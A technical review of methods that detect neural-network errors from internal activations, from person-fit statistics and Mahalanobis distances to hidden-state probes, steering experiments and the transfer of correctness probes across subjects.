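A detector of internal inconsistency has to compare the activations with those that usually accompany the output, unlike a correctness probe that reads the activations before the answer begins. Person-fit statistics similarly compare a person's answers with those expected from someone of that ability.

### The analogy with person fit

Each part of a person-fit analysis has a counterpart in a neural network:

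| Person fit | Internal inconsistency |
|---|---|
| One person taking a test | One run of the network on one input |
| The items | The neurons, or whole layers |
| Right and wrong answers | The activations |
| The person's ability | The output, such as the label "dog" |
| The answers expected at that ability | The activations seen with that output in a trusted reference set |
| Misfit | A large distance between the actual and the expected activations |

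As far as a literature search shows, researchers have applied standard person-fit statistics, such as lz, U3 and H^T, only to answers from people or language models, and not to a network's activations.

Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which are either active or output zero. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (2021) records which neurons are active as a string of 0s and 1s, and points out that the network computes a different linear function for each string. An earlier version by Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, *Predicting Unreliable Predictions by Shattering a Neural Network*, argues that a prediction is more reliable when many training examples have strings close to the one behind it. The method measures closeness because exact matches are too rare to be useful, since even a small network with 192 such neurons has 2^192 conceivable strings. The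 resulting detector did about as well as its competitors on both ordinary errors and out-of-distribution inputs.

Person fit also has a weakness that carries over to activations. Lucky guesses raise a test-taker's estimated ability, which makes those guesses look less surprising, and Snijders's correction to lz doesn't undo this. Similarly, a network computes its label from its last activations, so it labels a cat "dog" because those activations resemble a dog's. Comparing them with the activations for dogs may show nothing unusual.

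### Where the analogy breaks

Item response theory assumes that a person's answers are independent of one another once ability is fixed, and test designers treat dependence as a fault. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), which applies the Rasch model to a test for students, explains that overly predictable responses can be evidence that items depend on one another. In a network, dependence between neurons is unavoidable even once the label is fixed, because neurons in one layer share the same inputs and each layer's activations follow from those of the layer before.

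Ignoring correlations between neurons can cause many false alarms. Suppose 100 neurons always share the same value, which is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the neurons were independent, the sum of their squares would average 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. An input that sets them all to 1.5 gives a sum of 225, so a detector that assumes independence would place it nearly nine standard deviations above the mean. But 13 percent of ordinary inputs would give a value at least that far from zero.

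Most neurons also can't be put in a single order of difficulty, as test items can in the Rasch model, where one order holds for test takers of every ability. A neuron that is active for nearly every dog may be inactive for nearly every truck, so an analyst who ranked neurons by how often they are active would need a separate ranking for each label. And the number of active neurons can't be treated as a score, because being active is neither right nor wrong.

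Finally, activations are continuous, while lz needs the probability of each of two possible answers. Outfit is easier to adapt. It averages (X − P)² / PQ, the squared surprise in each answer divided by its variance. For a neuron, the mean activation for the label can replace P, and the variance can replace PQ:

(activation − mean)² / variance

Sastry and Oore tested a detector that adds up this quantity over features computed from the activations. The formula is a continuous form of outfit's, though they describe it as a one-dimensional distance and don't mention psychometrics. They note that adding the terms this way amounts to assuming the features are normally distributed and independent.

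### Two correlated neurons

Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on pictures labeled "dog", and their correlation is 0.9. One new picture gives the values (1.5, 1.5) and another gives (1.5, −1.5). If the neurons were independent, both pictures would have the same squared distance from the mean, 1.5² + 1.5² = 4.5.

The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two neurons with values a and b and correlation r, its square is

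d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

This gives 2.4 for the first picture and 45 for the second. Under a normal distribution, about 31 percent of dogs would be at least as far out as the first picture, but only about 1 in 6 billion would be as far out as the second. The two neurons normally rise and fall together, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of only 0.45. In the second picture the difference is 3, nearly seven standard deviations. Neither value is unusual on its own, so a detector that examines neurons one at a time would miss this picture.

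### Distance from the average for a label

The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance extends this calculation to a whole layer. For each label, a researcher takes the reference inputs that received it and computes two things: μ, the average activation of each neuron, and Σ, the table of variances and covariances. For a new input with activations z,

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ and Σ belong to the label that the network has just given. The inverse of Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the reference inputs hardly vary. The table can be very large. A layer of 128 neurons has 8,256 variances and covariances to estimate for each label, and a layer of 2,048 neurons has more than two million.

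Lee and colleagues used this distance in 2018 to detect out-of-distribution pictures. *SafetyCage* (Johnsen and Remonato, 2024) used it to detect errors on pictures like those a classifier was trained on. The classifier labeled 98 percent of 10,000 handwritten test digits correctly, and the reference set contained only training digits that the classifier had labeled correctly. Johnsen and Remonato measured each neuron's value before the ReLU step turns negative values into zero, because the distribution of these values is closer to a bell curve.

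If the values were exactly normally distributed, the squared distance would follow a chi-squared distribution. A cutoff based on that distribution was meant to flag 5 percent of right answers but flagged 23 percent. The normal approximation for lz fails in a similar way on short tests. With a cutoff taken from the observed distances, the detector flagged 5 percent of the right answers and 57 percent of the wrong ones.

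At Johnsen and Remonato's best cutoff, the distance flagged 117 of the 196 errors but also 526 correct answers, so fewer than one in five flagged answers was wrong. Most of the false alarms reflect how rare errors were. More importantly, the study did not compare the distance with the classifier's own confidence, so it doesn't show whether the activations added anything to it.

The researchers then trained the same kind of network on color pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, without tuning it for the task. It got only 49 percent of them right, and the distance detected its errors no better than guessing. The activations behind right and wrong answers overlapped almost completely, because the network had not learned to separate the classes. The first premise, that sound answers of one kind come with similar activations, therefore held only for the good classifier. This is a serious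 problem for a detector of incompetence, which is needed most when a classifier makes many errors.

### Ranges and nearest neighbors

Sastry and Oore use ranges instead of assuming a normal distribution. Each channel in their image classifiers responds to one feature at every position in the picture. Multiplying two channels position by position and adding up the products gives a number that is high when both features are strong in the same places. A Gram matrix is the table of these numbers for all pairs of channels in a layer. They also compute Gram matrices from higher powers of the activations, up to the tenth, which give more weight to the strongest activations.

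For each label, the method stores the lowest and highest value of every number over the training pictures that received the label. A new picture's value has a deviation of zero if it falls within the range for the picture's label. Otherwise, the deviation is the distance to the nearer end of the range, divided by the absolute value of that end. If the range is 2 to 5, a value of 6 has a deviation of (6 − 5) / 5 = 0.2. The method adds up the deviations in each layer, divides each sum by the layer's average sum on held-out familiar pictures, and adds the results.

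The detector worked very well when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the training pictures. On a network trained on ten classes of animals and vehicles, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.991 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.899 for softmax confidence. But when the unfamiliar pictures came from a similar collection with a hundred other classes, its AUROC was 0.790, below softmax confidence (0.864) and the Mahalanobis distance (0.882). The Mahalanobis detector had the advantage of being tuned on examples of the unfamiliar pictures, whereas the range-based detector needs only familiar ones.

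With a cutoff that accepted 95 percent of familiar pictures, the version based on outfit's formula detected 90 percent of unfamiliar ones on average, compared with 96 percent for the ranges. (Both averages leave out the similar collections.) Sastry and Oore attribute the difference to features that don't follow a normal distribution and to the use of a simple sum, which hides which layer deviated. As with the two correlated neurons, combinations contained information that the separate values did not, and on one network with a hundred classes, using features of pairs of channels instead of single channels raised the detection rate of the outfit-like version from 68 to 84 percent.

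Another way to avoid assumptions about the distribution is to compare the input directly with individual training examples, much as H^T compares a person with every other test taker. Papernot and Frosst describe one such method, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, in *How to know when machine learning does not know*. In each layer, it finds the k training examples whose activations are most similar to the new input's. It then counts how many of these neighbors, over all layers, have a different label from the one under test. The credibility of the label is the share of held-out labeled examples with a higher count.

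Suppose a network has four layers and the method finds ten neighbors in each. If 12 of the 40 neighbors disagree with the label, and only 3 percent of held-out examples have more than 12 disagreeing neighbors, the credibility is 0.03. In tests, a digit classifier had medium to high softmax confidence on many pictures of letters, but credibility was low for all of them.

Credibility was also mostly low for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. On altered traffic signs, softmax confidence was usually above 0.9, while credibility was mostly around 0.2. The alteration has a small effect in the early layers and a large one in the late layers, so neighbors in the early layers tend to have the true label and those in the late layers the wrong one. An attacker who knows about the method can target the first layer, so that the neighbors agree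 on the wrong label in every layer. But many pictures altered this way also look ambiguous to people.

An ordinary error can look internally consistent even without an attacker. If a cat resembles dogs at every layer, nearly all its neighbors will be dogs, and the label "dog" will have high credibility. The explanation by Papernot and Frosst covers unfamiliar, rotated and altered inputs but includes no separate result for ordinary errors.

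### Counting rare pairs

A Guttman error is a pair of answers that should seldom occur together. Similarly, Myllyaho, Nurminen and Mikkonen (2022), in *Node co-activations as a means of error detection*, counted pairs of neurons in a network that were active together but rarely had been in training. They called a pair rare if fewer than 5 percent of the training pictures that activated the first neuron also activated the second.

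One network was trained on nine kinds of clothing, with ankle boots left out. The rare pairs were then counted for each of 10,000 test pictures, 1,000 of which showed boots.

| Test pictures | Number | Mean rare pairs | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labeled | 8,265 | 39,026 | 9,380 | 739,477 |
| Wrongly labeled | 735 | 40,490 | 13,811 | 688,498 |
| Ankle boots | 1,000 | 115,803 | 85,318 | 494,998 |

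Boots had about three times as many rare pairs, on average, as correctly labeled clothes. Wrongly labeled clothes had only 4 percent more than correctly labeled ones, and the highest count came from a picture the network labeled correctly. The difference between right and wrong answers was statistically significant, but with thousands of pictures, even a difference too small to be useful can be statistically significant.

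Lowering the limit for rarity to 0.1 percent widened the gap between the averages. Wrongly labeled pictures of clothes then had a mean of 128 rare pairs, and correctly labeled ones had 61. But at least half of the pictures in every group had no rare pairs, so a few pictures with extreme counts accounted for the averages. Myllyaho and colleagues think the counts are more promising for detecting changes in a stream of inputs, since an average over many pictures is less affected by such extremes.

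The count also doesn't use the output. A pair is rare if it was rare over the whole training set, whatever the label. If the network labeled a cat "dog" while its activations were typical of cats, the count could be low even though the network is clearly internally inconsistent. A version closer to person fit would compute a separate set of rare pairs for each label.

### Detectors trained on failures

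Most of the detectors described so far learn only what is normal. Others learn from labeled failures, which often makes them more accurate, but they test a different claim. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are wrong and the activations behind them form their own cluster. A trained classifier can separate this cluster from the activations behind right answers, even though the activations in it are common. Its success would show that activations contain information about errors, but it would not show the second premise, that errors come with rare activations.

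Gorbett and Blanchard, in *Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, trained such detectors for three image classifiers, with a separate detector for each type of failure. Each detector was a linear classifier that received both the last hidden layer's activations and the softmax probabilities, so comparing it with softmax confidence roughly tests whether the activations add useful information. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors on familiar pictures and for detecting scenes from another collection.

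| Classifier trained on | Familiar errors: softmax | Familiar errors: detector | Foreign scenes: softmax | Foreign scenes: detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.930 | 0.939 | 0.928 | 0.989 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.876 | 0.994 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.853 | 0.898 | 0.830 | 0.983 |

The detector made far fewer mistakes than softmax confidence alone on foreign scenes. When detecting the classifier's errors on familiar images, it clearly helped only on ImageNet. Its gain on CIFAR-10 was small and could be noise, because the classifier made only 475 errors there, and on Tiny ImageNet it did worse than confidence alone. The results for scenes may be too favorable, because the detector was trained and tested on examples from the same collection and could have learned features of that collection that other unfamiliar images lack.

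Activations helped most when confidence was uninformative. Gorbett and Blanchard selected failures with a softmax confidence above 0.99999 on CIFAR-10. Confidence detected these failures with an AUROC of 0.51, while the activation-based detector reached 0.92. The failures included foreign, corrupted and altered pictures as well as errors on familiar ones, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would do on that last group alone.

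#### Changes across depth

*Detecting Neural Network Failures through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations* reports a much larger gain on ordinary errors. Its detector summarizes activations from five depths of a 50-layer classifier by their frequencies, their patterns at several scales, and simple statistics such as the mean and variance. A small network then learns from labeled failures, starting with natural errors, then errors on rotated or noisy pictures, and finally adversarial examples.

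The method assumes that activations change more abruptly from layer to layer when the classifier is about to make an error. The difference was small, with an average change of 6.99 for wrong answers and 6.86 for right ones, and a standard deviation of about 1 in each group. If both groups followed a bell curve, this measure alone would give an AUROC of about 0.54.

The full detector had an average AUROC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10 over three training runs, which scored 0.91, 0.50 and 0.96. The run that scored 0.50 did no better than chance. In a run that scored 0.91 with all the features, removing the frequency features that give the method its name raised the AUROC to 0.96, so the detector didn't need them.

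The comparison with softmax confidence is also doubtful. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.505 for confidence on the natural errors of a classifier with 94 percent accuracy. Gorbett and Blanchard measured 0.930 for the same type of network on the same image dataset. The paper attributes its low figures to the difficulty of natural errors, but Gorbett and Blanchard also tested natural errors. The Mahalanobis score of 0.327, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, also suggests a fault in the evaluation. Until someone explains these numbers, the reported advantage of 25 to 30 points is weak evidence that activations detect errors better than confidence does.

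#### Missing concepts in cancer scans

*Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (Ma, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from models that outline tumors on medical scans. The researchers counted an outline as a failure when it overlapped too little with the outline drawn by experts. To make the activations easier to interpret, they used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Some features corresponded to recognizable things, such as a tumor or a region of the prostate.

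On prostate scans, failures had fewer active features and weaker activations than successes. The averages for the two groups differed by more than 1.8 standard deviations, compared with less than 0.2 in the spectral study. In one failure, the features for the anatomy were active as usual, but the tumor feature was almost inactive.

The researchers trained a classifier on labeled failures, using features from six layers, and tested it on 158 scans from a different collection without further training. Its AUROC was 0.736, compared with 0.480 to 0.531 for four scores based on the model's output. Those scores were not trained on labeled failures, so a fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the output in the same way. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the activations and how much from the labels.

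The simplest measures in the study may be the most relevant to the second premise, because they need no labeled failures. On the new scans, successes and failures still differed by about 1.2 standard deviations in the number of active features and in their average strength. If the values were normally distributed with equal variance, either measure would have an AUROC of about 0.80, higher than the trained classifier's. Ma and colleagues do not report this comparison, but it would be easy to make and would show whether training on failures helped on the new scans or overfit the detector to the old ones.

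Even so, weak features are sometimes consistent with the output. The activations and the output disagree if the model outlines a tumor while its tumor feature is nearly inactive, but they agree if the feature is inactive and the model misses a real tumor. The classifier receives only the features, not the outline, so it may detect both kinds of failure without distinguishing them.

### Why unfamiliar inputs are easier to detect than errors

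A picture that shows none of the classes in the training data always gets a wrong label, so detecting such a picture is the same as detecting an error. On pictures that do show one of those classes, an activation score has to separate right answers from wrong ones within the same class, and most of the evidence suggests that it is much worse at this.

Part of the reason is that a distance score rises in every direction away from a class's center, while the risk of error rises only toward the other class. Softmax confidence falls as that risk rises. In the earlier example, inputs are single numbers drawn from two equally common bell curves, with centers at −2 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier gives every input above 0 the upper label. Inputs of 0.4 and 3.6 are equally far from the upper center, so a distance score rates them equally suspicious. But the label is wrong about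 17 percent of the time at 0.4 and less than once in a million times at 3.6.

Johnsen and Remonato suggest two changes that would take direction into account. A detector could test whether the activations fit any other label better than the one given. Alternatively, it could compare them with activations from past errors as well as from correct answers, which would make it a detector trained on failures.

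Gorbett and Blanchard tested whether a detector trained on other failures also recognizes ordinary errors. They trained it on foreign, corrupted and adversarial pictures but on no ordinary errors. It detected ordinary errors with an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.939 for the detector trained on them and 0.930 for plain softmax confidence. The activations behind the other failures thus helped somewhat to recognize ordinary errors, but relying on them was worse than using softmax confidence and ignoring the hidden layer. When Gorbett and Blanchard instead left the house numbers out of training, the detector still recognized them with an AUROC of 0.987.

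Familiar classes under unfamiliar conditions are an intermediate case, because the label may be right or wrong. In *SENA*, Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues (2023) scored detectors on whether they flagged wrong labels rather than unfamiliar pictures. Their method keeps the most typical activations for each class and flags a new picture if its activations are too far from them on average. The scores are Matthews correlations, which are 1 if the flags match the errors perfectly and 0 for guessing. Averaged over 16 tests with new classes, their method scored 0.73 and softmax confidence scored 0.44. Over 16 tests with familiar classes under changes such as blur and rotation, the scores were 0.44 and 0.31. The activation method also raised many false alarms on the changed pictures.

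These figures probably understate how well confidence can detect errors. The researchers chose its cutoff on the training pictures, where a network is usually more accurate and more confident than on new ones. The cutoff for their own method has a different flaw. For the label "dog", it depends on training pictures of dogs that the network mislabeled, but it must catch pictures of other things that the network labeled "dog".

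Ferreira and colleagues also found direct evidence against a strong form of the second premise. The activations behind some errors were closer to those behind right answers than the activations behind some right answers were to one another. Any distance cutoff that catches these errors will also reject some right answers.

The signal also appears at different depths. In every combination that Sastry and Oore tested, the early layers were much better than the late ones at revealing foreign pictures. For tumor outlines, Ma and colleagues found the reverse. Features from the early layers gave an F1 score of 44.5, compared with 57.6 for the deep layers and 63.5 for all six together. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that are correct. The networks and tasks were different, so depth may not be the only cause. But the contrast makes sense if a house number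 differs from an animal in its edges and textures, which early layers process, while a cat mistaken for a dog has ordinary edges and fur. The cat would then stand out only in the later layers, if at all, and those layers also produced the wrong label.

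## When a probe on the hidden state disagrees with the answer

A model can give a wrong answer because it lacks the information it needs, or because its hidden state contains the information but the model fails to use it. The hidden state can contradict the answer only in the second case. If a model says Brenda Johnston was born in Portland but has no record of her birthplace, a probe has no birthplace to read, and nothing inside the model conflicts with the answer.

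A probe trained to read the answer from the hidden state gives a second answer to compare with the model's own. Measuring how far the activations are from typical ones can indicate that something is odd, but not what the answer should have been.

### Reading an answer the model did not give

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) measured how often models fail to use information they hold. Each trial pairs eight nouns (entities) with eight action words (obligations). The prompt lists the pairs, adds 64 random tokens as interference, and then asks for one entity's obligation. If the list includes "baker: wait" and "pilot: sign", the right answer for the baker is "wait". The pairs change at random on every trial, so a model can't get the answer from its training.

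The probe reads the hidden state at the end of the question and picks one of 25 obligations. Because there are dozens of layers, a probe on one of them may do well by luck. The researchers therefore trained a probe for every layer on 200 trials, chose the best layer on another 200, and tested it on 200 that neither step had used. They did this three times for each of 16 public models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters.

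The main result is the probe's accuracy on the trials the model got wrong. The baseline was 0.125, the expected accuracy from picking one of the eight listed obligations at random. A probe that only predicted the model's answer would score zero, because that answer is wrong on all of these trials.

Across 14 models, the probe's average accuracy on wrong trials was 0.32, or 0.196 above the baseline (95 percent interval 0.101 to 0.296). The other two models made too few errors to include. Accuracy ranged from 0.08 on Pythia-410M, the smallest model, to 0.65 on OPT-1.3B.

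Some of these successes are lucky guesses. If the probe is right whenever the obligation is readable and otherwise guesses at random among the eight, an accuracy of 0.32 means the obligation was readable in about 22 percent of failures. In the rest, the model either lacked the information or held it in a form that this simple probe could not read.

The probe might also have relied on something simpler than the pairing, such as which obligation came last. To rule this out, the researchers kept the list unchanged and asked about each of the eight entities in turn. A probe that ignored the question would give the same reading every time and be right once in eight. The probe's accuracy averaged 0.371 above that level and exceeded it on 15 of the 16 models. The exception was Pythia-410M, which also had the lowest accuracy on wrong trials.

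The result depends on the task. On Pythia-1.4B's failures, the probe's accuracy was 0.64 with plain lists, but it fell close to the baseline when a later instruction replaced an entity's obligation or when a pair applied only in a stated part of the prompt. Many real tasks involve such updates, so answers that a probe can read but the model doesn't use may be less common there.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a similar gap on questions about cause and effect, where models can encode the direction of causation without expressing it in their yes-or-no answers. A probe trained on one set of these questions also worked on another set, but only in the model's later layers.

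### The signed disagreement score

The probe's confidence is the probability it assigns to its own reading. To turn this into a failure detector, Ravulapalli and colleagues count it as positive when the probe and the output agree and negative when they disagree:

c = confidence × (+1 if they agree, −1 if they disagree)

When a probe is 90 percent confident, the score is +0.9 if it predicts the same obligation as the model's answer and −0.9 if it predicts a different one. If the probe disagrees with only 30 percent confidence, the score is −0.3. The lower the score, the more likely the answer is to be wrong. Without the sign, a probe with 90 percent confidence would give a score of 0.9 whether it agreed with the answer or not.

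The sign accounts for nearly all of the benefit. The signed score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, which is measured as the gap between the raw scores of its two leading obligations. Raw probe confidence improved on the model's confidence by only 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. The signed score gained most where the probe read the pairs well, with an improvement of 0.269 on Pythia-1.4B. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, where the probe's accuracy on wrong trials was barely above the baseline, the signed score scored 0.048 lower than the model's confidence.

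Predictive entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, was a stronger baseline. The signed score beat it by 0.025 on average, with a 95 percent interval from −0.025 to 0.078, and did better on nine of the 16 models. Entropy also needs no probe or labelled trials. Ravulapalli and colleagues did not combine the signed score with entropy, so it is unclear whether disagreement would improve a detector that already uses entropy.

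### Steering toward the probe's answer

A probe can read information that has no effect on the model's answer. Ravulapalli and colleagues used steering, which changes the hidden state, to test whether the information could affect the answer. They computed the average activations for each obligation. Whenever the probe disagreed with the output, they pushed the activations away from the average for the model's answer and toward the average for the probe's answer, then let the remaining layers run. The method chooses the direction from the probe's reading and never uses the right answer.

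The steering trials used six pairs and a longer block of interfering text, so the accuracies differ from those in the main test.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 79% |
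| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 94% |

Accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points on average. A push of the same size in a random direction corrected only 2 to 18 percent of the wrong answers, so the improvement depended on the direction.

Steering did little for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. Even a push toward the known right answer repaired only 18 percent of its errors, which suggests that the activations at the chosen layer had little control over the output. The same problem appeared in four of eight smaller models, which the researchers tested without tuning the layer and strength for each one. Steering repaired at most 19 percent of failures on those four, and a push toward the right answer repaired no more than 38 percent. On the other four,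 all Pythia models, steering repaired 24 to 59 percent.

Successful steering proves that changing these activations can change the answer, but not that the model normally uses them to choose its answer.

### When the probe is wrong and the model is right

Suppose the list includes "baker: wait" and "pilot: sign", and the model correctly answers "wait" for the baker, but the probe predicts "sign" with 90 percent confidence. The signed score is −0.9, which strongly indicates an error, and steering would push the model from the right answer toward a wrong one.

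The steering results let us estimate how often the probe is wrong when it disagrees with the answer. In 1,000 trials at the rates in the table, Qwen2.5-14B gives 890 right answers and 110 wrong ones, and the probe disagrees with about 120 of the 1,000. Steering corrects about 57 wrong answers and makes about 50 right ones wrong, for a net gain of seven. The probe was wrong in each of those 50 or so cases, so at least four in ten disagreements were false alarms.

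Pythia-1.4B answers only 323 of 1,000 trials correctly. The probe disagrees with about 590 of its answers, and steering makes about 23 right answers wrong, which is 4 percent of the disagreements. A disagreement is therefore strong evidence of an error in a model that is wrong this often, but it would be much weaker evidence if the model were usually right.

Even on Qwen2.5-14B, the disagreements could help if someone reviewed the flagged answers instead of replacing them automatically. The 120 flagged answers would include up to 70 of the 110 errors. If they included 70, the error rate among the other 880 answers would be about 4.5 percent, compared with 11 percent across all 1,000.

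### Errors that resisted correction

Two earlier studies had much less success in correcting errors that a probe could detect. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict wrong answers, then steered each model along the average difference between the activations behind wrong and right answers. They tried six steering strengths, some in each direction, and corrected no errors in any model. In the five largest models, output confidence also detected errors better than the probe, by up to 0.10 AUROC.

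This method gives the model much less information than the steering in *Legible Failures*. The direction is the same for every question, so it can't specify a particular person or city. If a model never learned who won a battle, pushing it toward "correct" won't supply the name. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether models have information they don't use, since these models may not have had the information.

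A correction rate of exactly zero is also suspicious. It stayed at zero even when the researchers drew answers at random from the model's probabilities, which usually corrects a few wrong answers by itself. The steering may have damaged the output, or the scoring may have been faulty.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on medical triage, where a model has to recognize which patients need urgent attention. Doctors labelled 144 of 400 case descriptions as hazardous. The model caught 65 of these, or 45 percent, while a probe trained on the doctors' labels separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.982.

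The most successful of four steering methods corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Another method edited the features of a sparse autoencoder and changed no answers. A third edited the concepts related to each hazard in Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computation through named medical concepts. This corrected 17 of 85 misses but lost 25 of 47 correct detections, which was no better than editing random concepts.

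Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's internal knowledge and its actions. But they calculated it by subtracting a detection rate at one cutoff from an AUROC, which measures ranking over all cutoffs. The keyword search used to score the replies also missed some recommendations for urgent action, which made the measured detection rate too low. A refined search raised that rate from 45 to 73 percent.

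The probe may not have measured the model's knowledge of hazards either. Doctors wrote half of the descriptions for the study, and the other half were real patient messages. The doctors' half contained 132 of the 144 hazards, so a classifier given only the source of each description would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe reached 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing. It could have learned to recognize hazards, or the style of the doctors' descriptions, from the wording alone, even if the model had not inferred that the patient was in danger.

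### Recall or truth

Cheang and colleagues object that hidden-state probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its answer is true. That would explain why their probes detected fabrications far better than misconceptions, which the model produces by recall (for example, that Obama was born in Chicago).

Much of what the probes detected could be how familiar the model was with the subject. The number of views of a subject's Wikipedia page, a measure that uses no activations, separated LLaMA-3-8B's fabrications from its right answers with an AUROC of 0.87, not far below the probes' 0.91 to 0.93. For misconceptions, page views did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.48.

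Cheang and colleagues also trained the model to refuse questions that had led it to fabricate. It then refused 82 percent of new questions of this type, but only 28 percent of those that led to misconceptions. It refused a similar share, 29.5 percent, of the questions it had answered correctly, so it did not distinguish misconceptions from knowledge. Training it on questions that led to misconceptions raised its refusal rate on new questions of that type to only 33 percent.

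Stored knowledge can't explain the result of Ravulapalli and colleagues, because their pairs were new on every trial. But their probe recovers information given in the prompt, and that information may be false. If a prompt included the claim that Obama was born in Chicago, a similar probe would presumably output "Chicago". Such a probe could detect when a model misreports its prompt, but it couldn't detect mistakes in the prompt itself.

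Disagreement between the probe and the answer is suited to detecting errors in using information, such as mixing up two entries in a list. It can't detect a misconception that appears in both the hidden state and the answer. When a model fabricates an answer, its hidden state may contain no other answer for a probe to read, but a correctness probe can still detect the fabrication by picking up signs that the model has little to recall.

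### Correctness probes on new subjects

A model is most likely to be outside its competence on subjects for which nobody has marked its answers as right or wrong, so a correctness probe is useful there only if it transfers from other subjects.

The closest test of this is by Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. They gave four models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, medical exam questions that each came with a right or wrong answer, and trained probes to classify the answers as right or wrong. They then changed the questions' specialty, writing style and source, one at a time.

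In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) predicted whether Gemma-3-4B's answer would be wrong, using activations from just before the answer began. They used nine sets of medical questions and five sets of reading-comprehension questions.

| Study | What changed | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Medical specialty | Down 0.03 |
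| Mishra and colleagues | Writing style | Down 0.10 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Source of exam questions | Down 0.12 or 0.21, depending on the source |
| Jafar and colleagues | Medical collection | From 0.62 to 0.56 |
| Jafar and colleagues | Reading collection | From 0.76 to 0.71 |
| Jafar and colleagues | From medical to reading questions, or the reverse | Near 0.50, no better than guessing |

A new subject alone did little harm when the questions came from the same source. But a new subject often comes with a new source, style or type of question, and those changes did more harm.

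The medical probes also did no better than self-verification, in which the model judges its own answer. A user could get that judgment from the output, so the probes' success is not evidence that the models held knowledge they could not express.

One reason probes transfer poorly is that they learn shortcuts. If right answers in the training set tend to be shorter, a probe can use length instead of correctness. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to recognize whether the added word was appropriate. Right answers followed by "True" and wrong answers followed by "False" received the same label. Right and wrong answers were equally common under each label, so length did not predict the label.

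They trained these probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others, using three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. The new probes beat ordinary ones in five of six tests, with an average AUROC of 0.67 versus 0.62. On the original trivia set, the ordinary probes did better for two of the three models, as one would expect if they relied on shortcuts specific to that set. However, the two kinds of probe read activations at different positions, which may explain part of the difference.

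Another reason is that probes have too many inputs for the number of training examples. When Jafar and colleagues trained on eight medical collections and tested on the ninth, using all 2,560 activations gave an average AUROC of 0.63. Using 250 randomly chosen activations raised it to 0.68.

The signal may also differ between types of question. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each type from the average difference between the activations for right and wrong answers. In two of three models, the directions for science questions, high-school biology and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles to one another. A direction from the science questions helped choose answers in related school subjects but not on the misconceptions.

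The more encouraging results come from probes trained and tested on the same type of question. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) found that probes trained on trivia predicted success on other sets of factual questions, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. A probe in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) transferred well between school mathematics and olympiad problems. But Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, 2025) could only partly confirm earlier findings about truth signals, and found that generalizing to text written by language models remained difficult.

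Transfer also depends on the model. Kazei trained probes on one question set, tested them on two others, and measured how far each beat always guessing the more common result. On Llama 3.2 3B, the margin fell only from 18.9 to 15.2 percentage points. The probes for the Gemma and Qwen models did slightly worse than this baseline on average. Gemma's probes had done better than Qwen's on the original questions, so a good result there did not predict good transfer. Before relying on a correctness probe in a new subject, a user needs to grade at least some of the model's answers in that subject.

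## Detecting anomalies from trusted runs alone

Grading runs isn't always practical, because failures in a new job may be rare or hard to recognize. If some successes are easy to confirm, a detector can learn from those runs alone and flag any run that differs from them. Because it needs no examples of failure, it could in principle catch a kind of failure nobody has seen before.

### An ordinary output for an unusual reason

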